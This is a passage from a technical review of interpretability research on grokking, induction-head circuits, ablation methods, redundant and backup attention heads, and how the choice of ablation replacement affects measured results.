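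### Short changes in weight decay

To find out whether anything was changing on the plateau, Lin and Wang intervened. They took the complete state of training at one moment, made ten copies, and changed the weight decay slightly in each for 500 epochs. Five copies received increases of different sizes and five received decreases. After that they restored the original weight decay and trained each copy until it generalised or reached epoch 40,000. The quantity of interest was the shift in timing,

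$$\Delta T = T_{\text{changed}} - T_{\text{original}},$$

where each $T$ is the epoch at which test accuracy first reaches a set level, such as 90 per cent. They repeated the procedure from starting points 25 epochs apart along the plateau. Across parity matching, sparse parity and modular addition, this came to 70 baseline runs and 239,260 branches.

In an example run on parity matching, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and generalised after epoch 9,000. When the change in weight decay began before about epoch 5,000, its effect followed no stable pattern, and a strong increase might bring generalisation forward less than a weak one, or delay it. When the change began later, from somewhere between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, stronger increases brought generalisation forward more and stronger decreases delayed it more. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before the original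 run reached 90 per cent test accuracy, when its test accuracy was still at chance.

In a second comparison, Lin and Wang took the weights of a branch with changed weight decay and of the original run, each when it reached 95 per cent test accuracy, and computed the test loss at 51 points along the straight line between them. The loss often rose to a high barrier between the two ends when the change was made early, but the barrier almost vanished when it was made late. This suggests that an early change could send the network towards a different solution, while a late one mainly altered how soon it reached a similar one. In modular addition, the barriers were already low well before the effects became ordered, so the two need not happen together.

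The size of the weights doesn't explain the ordering. In the parity-matching runs, the overall weight norm stayed within about 4 per cent of its value at memorisation for most of the plateau, and its small changes were almost unrelated to the growing regularity of the responses.

The experiment shows that the network's response to weight decay changed long before its performance did, and that the established measures did not detect this change. It does not provide a warning 4,000 epochs in advance, because the responses at epoch 5,500 become known only after the branches have generalised, by which time the original run would have generalised too. The 4,000 epochs are also counted to the point where accuracy reaches 90 per cent, whereas the 50 epochs for restricted loss are counted to the point where the test loss begins to fall.

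The selection of runs limits how far the result extends. Lin and Wang screened 1,000 parity-matching runs, found 105 with a long plateau followed by one sharp rise, and analysed the first 30 of those. They selected the sparse-parity runs in a similar way. The 16 modular-addition runs needed no selection and showed particularly consistent results, so selection is unlikely to have produced the effect.

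These responses are not enough to identify a subcircuit. Weight decay acts on every weight in the network, and each branch yields a single number, the time at which the network generalised. If weight decay speeds up both matching and copying, a run in which matching develops last could have the same response map as one in which copying develops last. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) makes a similar point about earlier interventions on the delay, which carried no information about the structure a task requires. Locating the step would require intervening on particular parts of the network during training.

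### Controls for a claim of early detection

Untrained networks are the first thing to measure, because a score can be high before any learning has taken place. For multiplication modulo 97, random numbers in place of neural activity scored below 0.02 to 0.03 in 95 per cent of cases on Sivasankar's measure. For untrained networks the corresponding level was 0.24, about ten times as high, apparently because averaging over answers creates some structure by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple way to turn such a comparison into a test. If $B$ randomised networks are measured and $k$ of them score at least as high as the trained one, then

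$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

If none of 200 untrained networks has as high a value, $p$ is about 0.005. This would rule out the architecture and the averaging as explanations, but not the many changes that any training produces.

Those changes make a memorisation baseline necessary. Researchers should report when the network fitted its training data and show that their measure adds information beyond that date and the weight norm. In *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026), a measure of the shape of a network's representations at first had a correlation of −0.80 with changes in validation accuracy during grokking. Most of that correlation came from weight decay shrinking the representations. A version that ignored scale had a correlation of −0.33, too weak for the paper to claim as a finding.

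A network trained on random answers is another baseline, since it can memorise but has no rule to discover. It has to be compared with the grokking network at the same points in training. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) included such networks to rule out an effect of continued training and weight decay, but never analysed them at epochs matched to the grokking runs, so it showed only that networks trained on random answers do not generalise.

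Judging an early signal requires both its lead over the change and the correlation between the times of the two. A single run can give a lead but not a correlation, so several seeds are necessary. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their seed and tried to forecast when each would acquire induction heads. The signal was the formation of a previous-token head, which copies information from each token to the next one for an induction head to use. The rank correlation was 0.977, with a median lead of 975 steps. A threshold on the ordinary training loss had the same correlation but a median lead of 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

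Even a consistent lead in steps may not carry over to other training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between signal and event grew by a factor of 2.27. The signal came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the event, about 84 per cent, and a forecast based on this fraction succeeded in all five new runs. This work is also a preprint and covers only small models and one ability, but it shows that an early signal can predict timing in some settings, even though synchronisation did not.

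A stated threshold, fixed before looking at the test runs, is needed because almost any measure can have a long lead if the threshold is low enough. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, show the cost. Their alarm goes off when a network's outputs stop following a simple linear forecast, and they tried it on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not:

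| Forecast error that sets off the alarm | Grokking runs detected in time | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the run's baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two successive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The rule with the longest lead goes off in nearly every run. On another set of seeds, the middle rule detected none of the grokking runs.

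Small choices in applying a threshold can matter as much as its level. On one of Sivasankar's groups, an early version of the measure counted two mathematically equivalent descriptions of each frequency separately, and rounding errors split the neurons between them. Under that rule, 6 of 20 networks counted as synchronising before grokking. Merging the two descriptions raised the number to 17, and requiring the score to last for 500 steps lowered it to 10.

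A study can count an early signal's false alarms only if some of its runs never acquire the ability. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quantity related to effective rank fell below a threshold before generalisation in all ten transformer runs, by 1,020 steps on average. The quantity also collapsed in MLPs that did not grok, which the transformer runs could not have shown because all ten generalised.

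Howe also designed training runs to trigger false alarms. In the original language, induction was of no use to networks that saw no repeated text. They didn't form previous-token heads either, so the signal gave no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. Ten networks trained on this language, again unable to learn induction, all formed the previous-token head, and the signal gave a false alarm in every one. The signal had correctly detected a component that induction heads need, but these networks used it for something else.

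## Cutting connections to the output in an induction circuit

A previous-token head contributes to induction only if a head in a later layer uses its output. An ablation that removes only a head's direct effect on the final scores will miss this contribution. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran such an ablation on a small transformer. By the end of training, the direct effect of the whole first layer had become almost irrelevant, but further ablations showed that the network still depended on that layer.

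### The circuit on five tokens

In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, A and B are items and 0 and 1 are their labels. The network has to give the label of the last item, which is 0 because 0 followed A earlier.

To see how two attention heads can solve this together, one needs a little more detail about what a head computes. At each position it derives three vectors from the residual stream, called the query, the key and the value. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ and the resulting output are

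$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i} p_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The weights $p_{ij}$ make up the attention pattern and depend on how well the query at one position matches the keys at that position and earlier ones. The values determine what information the head carries from the positions it attends to.

The induction circuit works as follows:

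1. In layer 1, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies what it finds there. The position of the 0 now holds the label itself and a record that A came before it. The position of the 1 holds a similar record of B.
2. In layer 2, the induction head forms its query from the last token, A. It reads its keys from the records that the previous-token head left, so only the key at the 0 matches.
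3. The induction head takes the value at that position, which contains the label 0, and adds it to the stream at the last position. This raises the logit for 0.

One layer is not enough for this. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a head on its own computes each attention score from just two tokens, and a 0 by itself contains no information about the item before it.

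If the matching key gives $q\cdot k = 4$ and the other four positions give 0, the induction head puts an attention weight of $e^4/(e^4+4) = 0.93$ on the label 0 and about 0.02 on each other position. Without the previous-token head, all five scores are 0 and every position gets an attention weight of 0.2. The induction head's parameters have not changed, but its attention no longer singles out the label that belongs to A.

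There is good evidence that real networks work roughly like this. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a test on two-layer transformers without MLPs. His team replaced the previous-token head's attention with a fixed pattern that always attends one token back. This avoided 99 per cent of the increase in loss that removing the head would have caused. A simple idealised pattern for the induction head avoided about 65 per cent, and another 10 per cent when it could also match the last two tokens instead of one. The description of the previous-token head is therefore nearly complete, but the description of the induction head is rougher.

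Other networks may use a different circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that in GPT-2, an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions. The induction head then attends one position later. A progress measure that tracked only previous-token heads would not detect this version.

### The task and the network

In Singh and colleagues' task, the items are images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. A frozen, pretrained image-recognition network turns each image into a vector. The main experiments used 50 characters, with one image of each, and five labels. Every sequence has two image-label pairs with different characters, then a repeat of one of the images. The labels are random in each sequence, so memorising which label goes with which character doesn't help. There were 78,400 different training sequences.

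The transformer had two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLPs, and it was trained only to give the correct final answer. Singh and colleagues tested it on 100 new characters to check that the matching half of the circuit worked on unfamiliar items. They also tested it on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training, to check that the copying half was general.

Random guessing among five labels would give 20 per cent accuracy. The network soon reached about 50 per cent and stayed there, with a loss of about $\log 2 = 0.69$, because it had learned to split its probability between the two labels in the sequence but not to choose between them. After a phase change, its accuracy was 99.99 per cent and it also did well on both tests. This was not grokking, because performance on new inputs did not lag far behind performance on the training data. The short context probably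 helped the network learn quickly, since *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads emerge more slowly when contexts are longer.

### Induction strength and earlier measures

Singh and colleagues tracked the circuit with a progress measure called induction strength. For each layer 2 head, it is the attention from the last item to the correct label minus the attention from the last item to the incorrect one:

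$$s = p_{\text{last}\to\text{correct}} - p_{\text{last}\to\text{incorrect}}.$$

In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, induction strength is the attention from the fifth token to the second minus the attention from the fifth token to the fourth. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the idealised head above scores about 0.91. Induction strength rose during the phase change. All eight heads in layer 2 developed some, and head 3 (counting from 0) developed it first and most strongly.

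The measure is related to two older ones. Olsson and colleagues had defined induction heads as heads that do two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens. They attend to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching), and their output raises the logit of the token they attend to (copying). The prefix matching score averages the relevant attention weights. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applied this score to Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and found that about 3 per cent of them scored 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98.

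Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, used a task much like Singh's, typically with eight item-label pairs and 32 possible labels, and a network with one head in each of two attention layers. He tracked four quantities:

- the attention each token pays to the one before it, in layer 1
- the attention the last item pays to the correct label, in layer 2
- the total attention the last item pays to all the labels, in layer 2
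- the probability that the network predicts a label that is present in the sequence.

Total attention to labels and the probability of predicting one of the labels in the sequence rose during a slow early phase. Choosing at random among those labels is enough to raise accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Attention to the previous token and to the correct label rose only at the abrupt transition that followed.

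Reddy's measures usefully track each layer separately, but induction strength, which is computed in layer 2, also depends on layer 1. In the example with invented scores, removing the previous-token head lowers the induction head's strength from 0.91 to 0 without changing the induction head itself. A strength of 0 is also ambiguous, because a head scores 0 whether it attends to both labels equally or to neither.

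Attention to the right label also does not guarantee that a head copies it well. Singh and colleagues gave individual layer 2 heads a perfect attention pattern with the other layer 2 heads switched off, and in most cases the remaining head's accuracy was still far from perfect. Head 7 reached about 71 per cent accuracy on the training sequences.

### Direct-path ablation

To find out which layer was producing the answers, Singh and colleagues cut the connection between layer 1 and the output. Leaving out rescaling, the logits of their network are

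$$\text{logits} = U\big(h_0 + a_1 + a_2(P,V)\big).$$

Here $U$ is the output matrix, $h_0$ is the representation of the last token itself, and $a_1$ is what the layer 1 heads add at its position. The contribution of layer 2, $a_2$, depends on its attention patterns $P$ and its values $V$. Layer 2 computes both from the residual stream, which includes layer 1's output, so layer 1 can affect the answer directly through $a_1$ and indirectly through $P$ or $V$.

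Direct-path ablation removes the direct contribution and leaves the indirect ones in place:

1. Run the intact network on a sequence and store the patterns and values of every head in layer 2.
2. Run the network on the same sequence again, with the outputs of all layer 1 heads set to zero.
3. When this second run reaches layer 2, insert the stored patterns and values in place of the ones it would have computed.
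4. Record the answer, and repeat for the other sequences to obtain the accuracy and loss.

Cutting layer 1's direct connections to the output lowered the finished network's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent. By the end of training, layer 1 was contributing almost nothing directly to the answers.

Singh and colleagues then repeated the ablation at checkpoints throughout training and plotted the change in loss, which makes this change a progress measure. Before the phase change, cutting the direct path increased the loss. This effect shrank as the induction heads formed, and had almost disappeared by the end of training. When they instead cut the connection from layer 2 to the output, the increase in loss grew over training, especially after the phase change.

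They suggest that layer 1 may have used skip-trigrams early in training. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if X came earlier and the current token is Y, make Z more likely", and a single attention head can implement it. This would fit the plateau, because a layer 1 head could attend from the last item to both labels and raise the logits of both, which is enough for 50 per cent accuracy.

### What happens without the stored patterns or values

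The third step of the ablation gives layer 2 everything it would normally have received from layer 1, so the falling curve is not evidence that layer 1 was useful only early in training.

Singh and colleagues tested the indirect contributions by restoring only one of the two stored quantities. A pattern-preserving ablation removes the outputs of layer 1 and restores the layer 2 patterns, but layer 2 recomputes its values from the stream without those outputs. A value-preserving ablation restores the values, and layer 2 recomputes the patterns. The table compares the results with those expected from an idealised circuit in which layer 1 only supplies the records for matching.

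| Restored in layer 2 | Layer 2 input to the output | Expected accuracy in the idealised circuit | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and values | $a_2(P, V)$ | 100% | 99.98% |
| Patterns only | $a_2(P, V')$ | 100% | 55% |
| Values only | $a_2(P', V)$ | 50% | 11% |

A prime marks a quantity that layer 2 computed without layer 1's output. The idealised circuit should still work without layer 1's contribution to the values, because the label is already in the residual stream before layer 1 acts. Without layer 1's contribution to the attention patterns, accuracy should fall to 50 per cent, because the circuit would still copy labels but attend equally to both.

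The 55 per cent result shows that the real network departs from this ideal. Its layer 2 heads still attended to the right places, so the errors must have come from what they copied. When layer 2 copies a label to the output, it evidently relies on something layer 1 does to the stream. Researchers call this V-composition, for "value", and distinguish it from K-composition, which works through keys and lets an induction head find the right label. Singh and colleagues point out that their networks differ in this respect from those Olsson and colleagues studied.

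The result of 11 per cent is below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five labels, so it can't simply measure how much ability remains. Setting the outputs of all eight heads to zero gives layer 2 an input unlike any in its training, and its attention may have gone to positions that systematically favoured wrong labels. The ablation shows that layer 2's patterns depend heavily on layer 1, but the size of the fall probably also reflects the use of zeros.

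Olsson and colleagues had already used the pattern-preserving method, ablating heads while keeping attention patterns fixed, to measure how much each head contributes to the output. They justify this for attention-only networks by pointing out that, once the patterns are fixed, the logits are almost exactly a sum of separate contributions from the heads. The method is sensible for measuring what a head contributes to the logits through the information it moves. But by design it excludes a head's effect on where later heads attend, and producing that effect is the main function of a previous-token head.

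### Separating the heads that match from the heads that copy

Singh and colleagues had identified heads 1, 2 and 5 of layer 1 as previous-token heads by inspecting attention patterns. They removed these three together and, in a separate test, the other five together. All the heads in layer 2 stayed active.

| Layer 1 heads removed | Accuracy with layer 2 patterns restored | Accuracy with layer 2 values restored |
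|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 (previous-token heads) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 34.27% | 99.32% |

Restoring the attention patterns keeps the ablation from affecting matching, so any large drop that remains must involve copying. Removing the previous-token heads in this condition caused a drop of only 0.14 percentage points, so copying hardly depends on them. Restoring the values instead let the ablation affect matching, and removing the same heads then caused a drop of about 30 points. The heads therefore mainly help layer 2 match.

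The other five heads show the opposite pattern. Removing them made little difference to accuracy as long as layer 2 kept its original values, but accuracy fell to about a third when layer 2 recomputed the values without them. These heads mainly help with copying, and head 6 seems to be the most important of them.

The pattern-preserving and value-preserving ablations are much more informative than the direct-path ablation, which indicated that none of the eight heads mattered. They separate the heads into two roles. These role assignments are specific to this trained network. In a network with different starting weights, other heads would presumably have these roles.

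The effects of removing heads do not simply add up. With the patterns restored, removing five heads left an accuracy of 34.27 per cent, but removing the three previous-token heads as well raised it to 55 per cent. Singh and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads can interfere with the values. These heads add information about an image to the position of a label, and layer 2 may pick up some of it along with the label it should copy. The intact network works almost perfectly, so its other heads presumably offset this interference.

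There is a similar discrepancy with the values restored. Removing the five other heads lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point while the previous-token heads were in place, but from 69.87 to 11 per cent once those heads were gone. Since layer 2 had the same restored values in both cases, most of this difference must have come through its attention patterns. The five heads can evidently affect matching, either because they carry some useful information about the preceding item or because they keep the stream closer to what layer 2 was trained on. The division of labour in the table is real, but it describes what each group does while the other is present.

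One could also look for these connections in the weights, without running the network. The composition score compares the output matrix of a layer 1 head with the key matrix of a layer 2 head:

$$\frac{\lVert W_O W_K\rVert}{\lVert W_O\rVert\,\lVert W_K\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when the layer 1 head writes in directions from which the layer 2 head reads. Replacing $W_K$ with the value matrix $W_V$ gives the corresponding score for copying. Singh and colleagues found that these scores did pick out the strongest connections, such as the ones from head 2 to the keys of heads 1 and 3 in layer 2, and from head 6 to the values of the same head 3. Overall, though, the scores were much noisier and harder to interpret than the ablations. A high score also shows only that a connection is possible, not that the network uses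 it.

### Reading the curve correctly

The direct-path curve tracks how much the network's performance depends on what layer 1 sends straight to the output. It supports the claim that layer 2 took over producing answers around the phase change. But we can't use it to determine whether layer 1 stopped writing useful information for the output, because the same contribution affects the loss less once the network is confident.

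For example, suppose there are only two possible answers and layer 1 always adds 1 to the right answer's lead. If the total lead is 1, removing layer 1's contribution raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69. If layer 2 has raised the total lead to 9, removing layer 1's contribution raises the loss only from 0.0001 to 0.0003. The measured effect almost vanishes, although layer 1's contribution to the output hasn't changed. Plotting the change in the logits next to the change in the loss would help distinguish a contribution that has shrunk from one that is the same size but now has little effect on the loss.

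The curve also leaves out both of layer 1's indirect roles, which are the ones that matter in this network at the end of training. The same problem can arise in large language models, where many more layers can process a head's output before it reaches the logits. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that attends from a word in one language to the word that should come next in another. It had a high prefix matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, and it did not always directly raise the logit of the right word. They guess that later layers have to process its output first. Measuring only the head's direct effect would underestimate its contribution.

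One remedy is to run the pattern-preserving and value-preserving ablations at every checkpoint, not only on the finished network. This would give separate curves for layer 1's contributions to matching and to copying, and show when the network began to depend on each.

Even these curves could not show which part of the circuit formed last. Removing fully formed previous-token heads does no harm until layer 2 can use their output, so the curve for matching would rise only once both the heads and layer 2 were ready, like the product of the matching and copying scores in the earlier example. An ablation at a checkpoint measures a part in combination with the rest of the network at that checkpoint, so Singh and colleagues had to intervene during training to separate the circuit into three subcircuits.

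## Redundant parts and misleading ablations

An ablation can also miss a part that sends its output straight to the answer, if another part does the same job. Suppose a wrong answer scores 3, and the right answer would score 0 without heads A and B, which each add 5 to it. In the intact network, the right answer scores 10. Removing either head alone lowers its score to 5, which is still the higher score, but removing both lowers it to 0. Each head therefore looks dispensable when removed alone, although the network needs at least one of them.

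The loss is more sensitive than accuracy here. If these are the only two candidates, removing one head raises the loss from 0.001 to 0.13, and removing both raises it to 3.05.

Suppose the network also has a third head, C, which adds only 1 to the right answer's score. Removing C doesn't change the accuracy either, so single removals can't distinguish it from A and B. Switching off every head except one can. The right answer still wins by 5 to 3 when only A is left on, but it loses by 1 to 3 when only C is.

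Removing one head tests whether it is necessary when all the others are available, while keeping only that head tests whether it is sufficient without them. The redundant heads A and B are each sufficient, and neither is necessary. Keep-only tests can also mislead. A previous-token head and an induction head work in sequence, so each would look useless if kept alone, even though removing either would break the circuit.

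### Eight induction heads

Singh and colleagues ran both tests on the layer 2 heads of their finished network and left layer 1 intact.

| Active heads in layer 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except one of the weaker heads | Almost unchanged |
| All except head 3, the strongest | About 98% |
| Only head 3 | About 98% |
| Only head 2 | 75% |
| Only head 5 | 65% |

Removing head 3 lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points. (Singh and colleagues give the drop as 1 per cent in one place and the remaining accuracy as about 98 per cent in another.) On its own, head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences, so it does about as well alone as the other seven heads do together. Someone who only removed heads would miss this and conclude that head 3 contributed a point or two and the other seven nothing.

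The keep-only results also agreed better with the progress measure. Heads with higher induction strength tended to reach higher accuracy alone across five networks with different starting weights. Singh and colleagues then switched the heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and the loss fell at every step, even when they left head 3 off. They call the heads' effect additive. The steady fall suggests that the weaker heads contribute something, but it doesn't prove that their contributions are strictly additive.

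All the heads in layer 2 read the residual stream at the same point, so removing one can't change what the others write. The network still predicts the right label when a head is removed because the other heads already favour that label strongly enough.

Redundant heads may still differ from one another. Singh and colleagues considered, but did not settle, whether the later heads form to correct head 3's mistakes. If so, the later heads should do especially well on the 1,553 sequences that head 3 gets wrong. Head 5 did worse on them, at 56 per cent compared with 65 per cent overall, which suggests that those sequences are simply harder. The evidence on copying was more favourable to the idea. When each head was given a perfect attention pattern, head 3 made relatively more mistakes on two of the five labels, and heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two.

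Removing heads one at a time was just as misleading in layer 1, where head 2 appeared to be the only important previous-token head. When Singh and colleagues instead kept only one head in each layer, layer 1 heads 1, 2 and 5 could each support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The best pair, head 2 in layer 1 and head 3 in layer 2, reached 90 per cent accuracy with the original layer 2 values restored.

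### Learning with one head

The finished network can do without most of its layer 2 heads, but those heads might still have been necessary for learning. To find out, Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same starting weights once for each of the eight heads, with only that head active in layer 2. Every network reached near-perfect accuracy on the training sequences, but its phase change came later than in the full network.

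The extra heads therefore weren't needed to learn the task, but they made learning faster, which no ablation of the finished network could have shown.

Head 3 learned fastest on its own, which may be why it became the strongest in the full network. Speed doesn't explain the order in which the other heads formed, since head 1 formed second in the full network but was the third slowest alone. Training head 3 with any one other head brought the loss curve close to the full network's, so most of the gain in speed came from adding a second head.

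These runs show what each head can learn, which may differ from what it does in the full network. The same caveat applies to the neurons that Clauw and colleagues retrained.

### What a flat removal curve can mean

Redundancy is a particular problem for researchers who repeat a removal test at every checkpoint and plot the result as a progress measure. In the example with heads A and B, suppose that A forms first:

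| Checkpoint | A adds | B adds | Intact network | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Right | Right | Right |

Removing B never changes the answer, so its removal curve is flat, just as it would be if B had never formed. The curve for A rises at the second checkpoint and returns to zero at the third. A contributes exactly as much at the end as it did before, but this curve could easily be mistaken for that of a temporary mechanism.

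A flat removal curve may therefore mean either that nothing formed or that a substitute formed too. A keep-only test at each checkpoint would distinguish the two cases, since B alone gives the right answer only at the third checkpoint. Removing A and B together would show that the network depends on the pair, but not when B formed. A measure computed separately for each head can also reveal redundant heads, as induction strength did for the seven weaker heads in Singh and colleagues' network.

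Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. A researcher could test all 256 combinations of eight heads at every checkpoint of a small network. But a circuit of 400 connections has $2^{400}$ combinations (Senthil Kumar, 2026, *Circuit Condensation*).

Senthil Kumar's experiments show that removing connections one at a time can reveal little in language models. Kumar used a method called condensation, which trains a small add-on to a finished model so that a chosen behaviour uses fewer connections. The study covered four behaviours in eight models and compared the condensed circuits with ones found in the unmodified models. In the unmodified models, the median share of connections whose removal alone lowered accuracy by at least five points was zero. For induction, it was still only 12 per cent in the condensed circuits. Yet removing the whole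 condensed induction circuit lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to 0, while removing the same number of random connections lowered it only to 96 per cent.

### Backup heads and self-repair

In Singh and colleagues' network, removing one layer 2 head does not change how the others behave. In deeper networks, later parts may change their output in response to an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported an example in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, others, which they called backup name movers, took over.

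*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in experiments on factual recall. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues were surprised that a model would be protected against a kind of damage that never occurs in normal use. They also warned that ranking components by the total effect of ablating them doesn't fully reflect how the intact network computes.

Self-repair hides a part more thoroughly than spare capacity does. Suppose that A adds 5 to the right answer's score, and that B adds 1 while A is working but 5 when A is missing. The intact total is 6. Removing either head lowers it by 1, to 5, and removing both lowers it by 6. If $d$ is the damage to the score, the interaction between the heads is

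$$I_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B = 6 - 1 - 1 = 4.$$

When both heads always add 5 to the score, ablating either one lowers it by 5 and ablating both lowers it by 10, so the interaction is zero. In that case, plotting the score instead of the accuracy is enough to reveal each head. With self-repair, even the score barely changes until both heads are ablated.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads compensate for the loss of name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the right name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups at their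 outputs from the intact model. The lead then fell by about 0.57 more than when the backups could respond.

Their method measures the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranks the heads as likely backups by how much the effect grows. In the example, the effect of removing B grows from 1 to 5. The ranking placed a known backup above another head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking based on the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the result doesn't simply reflect how badly the ablation disrupts the model.

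Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in the intact network. Both can have the same activation and the same slope of the output with respect to that activation, and removing either can have no effect. A progress measure that uses only these measurements could miss the formation of a backup. Senthil Kumar's condensed circuit for the same task may be an example of this problem. It kept all three name movers but dropped three of the eight backups, possibly because the method ranks connections in a model whose name movers are still working.

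Researchers can use the conditional method only if they already know the main heads. It also worked less well beyond this example. In tests on four kinds of mechanism, its ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Repair as a standing counterweight

Rushing and Nanda (2024) concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have a single mechanism, which doesn't require any part to switch on. In their account, some later parts constantly counteract an earlier signal. When an ablation removes the signal, they stop counteracting it, which looks like repair.

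They tested the idea on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from these neurons in steps instead of deleting it. On their scale, $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite statement. They found that a later component's contribution to the right verdict roughly follows a straight line:

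$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

If "own" is 0 and $\gamma$ is −2, the component lowers the right verdict's lead by 2 in the intact model and has no effect once the signal is removed. Removing the signal therefore raises the component's contribution from −2 to 0, although the way it responds to the signal hasn't changed.

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights with a negative $\gamma$. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths that they had left out of the fit. They acknowledge that other smooth curves might have predicted these results too, and the main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer.

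Gong and colleagues' measurements are at least partly consistent with this account, because the backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation. On either account, the effect of removing a head includes the response of later parts of the network. If that effect shrinks during training, the head may have weakened, or later parts may have started to respond more strongly to its absence.

### The value that replaces a part

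The same scale shows why different ablations of one part can disagree. Replacing a neuron's activation with the value $v$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between its activations on a statement and on the opposite statement, and $\Delta$ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the original one. Take a neuron with an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so that $m$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4. For the true statement, the possible replacements have these strengths:

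| Replacement | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| 6, the original activation | 1 |
| 4, the midpoint | 0 |
| 2, the activation on the false statement | −1 |
| 0 | −2 |

Zero ablation moves this neuron's activation past the midpoint, twice as far as the false statement would, so it does more than erase the neuron's signal. Mean ablation is close to $\lambda = 0$ on average, but it can be far off for a pair of statements whose activations differ only slightly.

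Ahmad and colleagues studied finished models, but the formula implies a problem with repeating an ablation across checkpoints. Early in training, the same neuron might have activations of 4.1 and 3.9 on the two statements. Zero ablation would then have a $\lambda$ of −40, and almost all the activity it removed would be common to both statements. A zero-ablation curve could therefore change shape because the strength of the intervention had changed. Replacing the activation with its value on the opposite statement keeps $\lambda$ at −1 throughout.

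Senthil Kumar used this kind of replacement to avoid the unfamiliar inputs that zeros produce. The choice of replacement completely changed some results. In one task, a model has to complete the description of a Python function by picking the right argument name out of four. With replacements from a matched prompt, the final condensed circuits for three of the models scored between 97 and 100 per cent. Under mean ablation, a circuit of 64 connections in Gemma-3-1B and one of 512 in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0, while one of 512 in Llama-3.2-1B scored 92 per cent.

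A score of 0 is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the average values probably made the models more likely to choose wrong names. Condensation doesn't seem to be the cause, because circuits from the unmodified models were similarly sensitive when Senthil Kumar removed a comparable share of their connections. Those that tolerated other replacements generally kept most of the network.

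Keep-only tests depend more on the choice of replacement than single removals do, because they replace nearly everything. In Singh and colleagues' network, a weak head may score low when kept alone partly because switching off the other seven heads puts the network in an unusual state. That is a less plausible explanation for head 3's score of 98 per cent.

Replacements from a matched prompt can also miss important parts of the network. A head that recognises Python code would have much the same output on two prompts that both contain Python, so swapping one output for the other would change little, even if the task depended on that head. Plotting the curve with two kinds of replacement would help show whether a bend comes from the network or from the ablation.

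## Why parts that learn together produce similar curves

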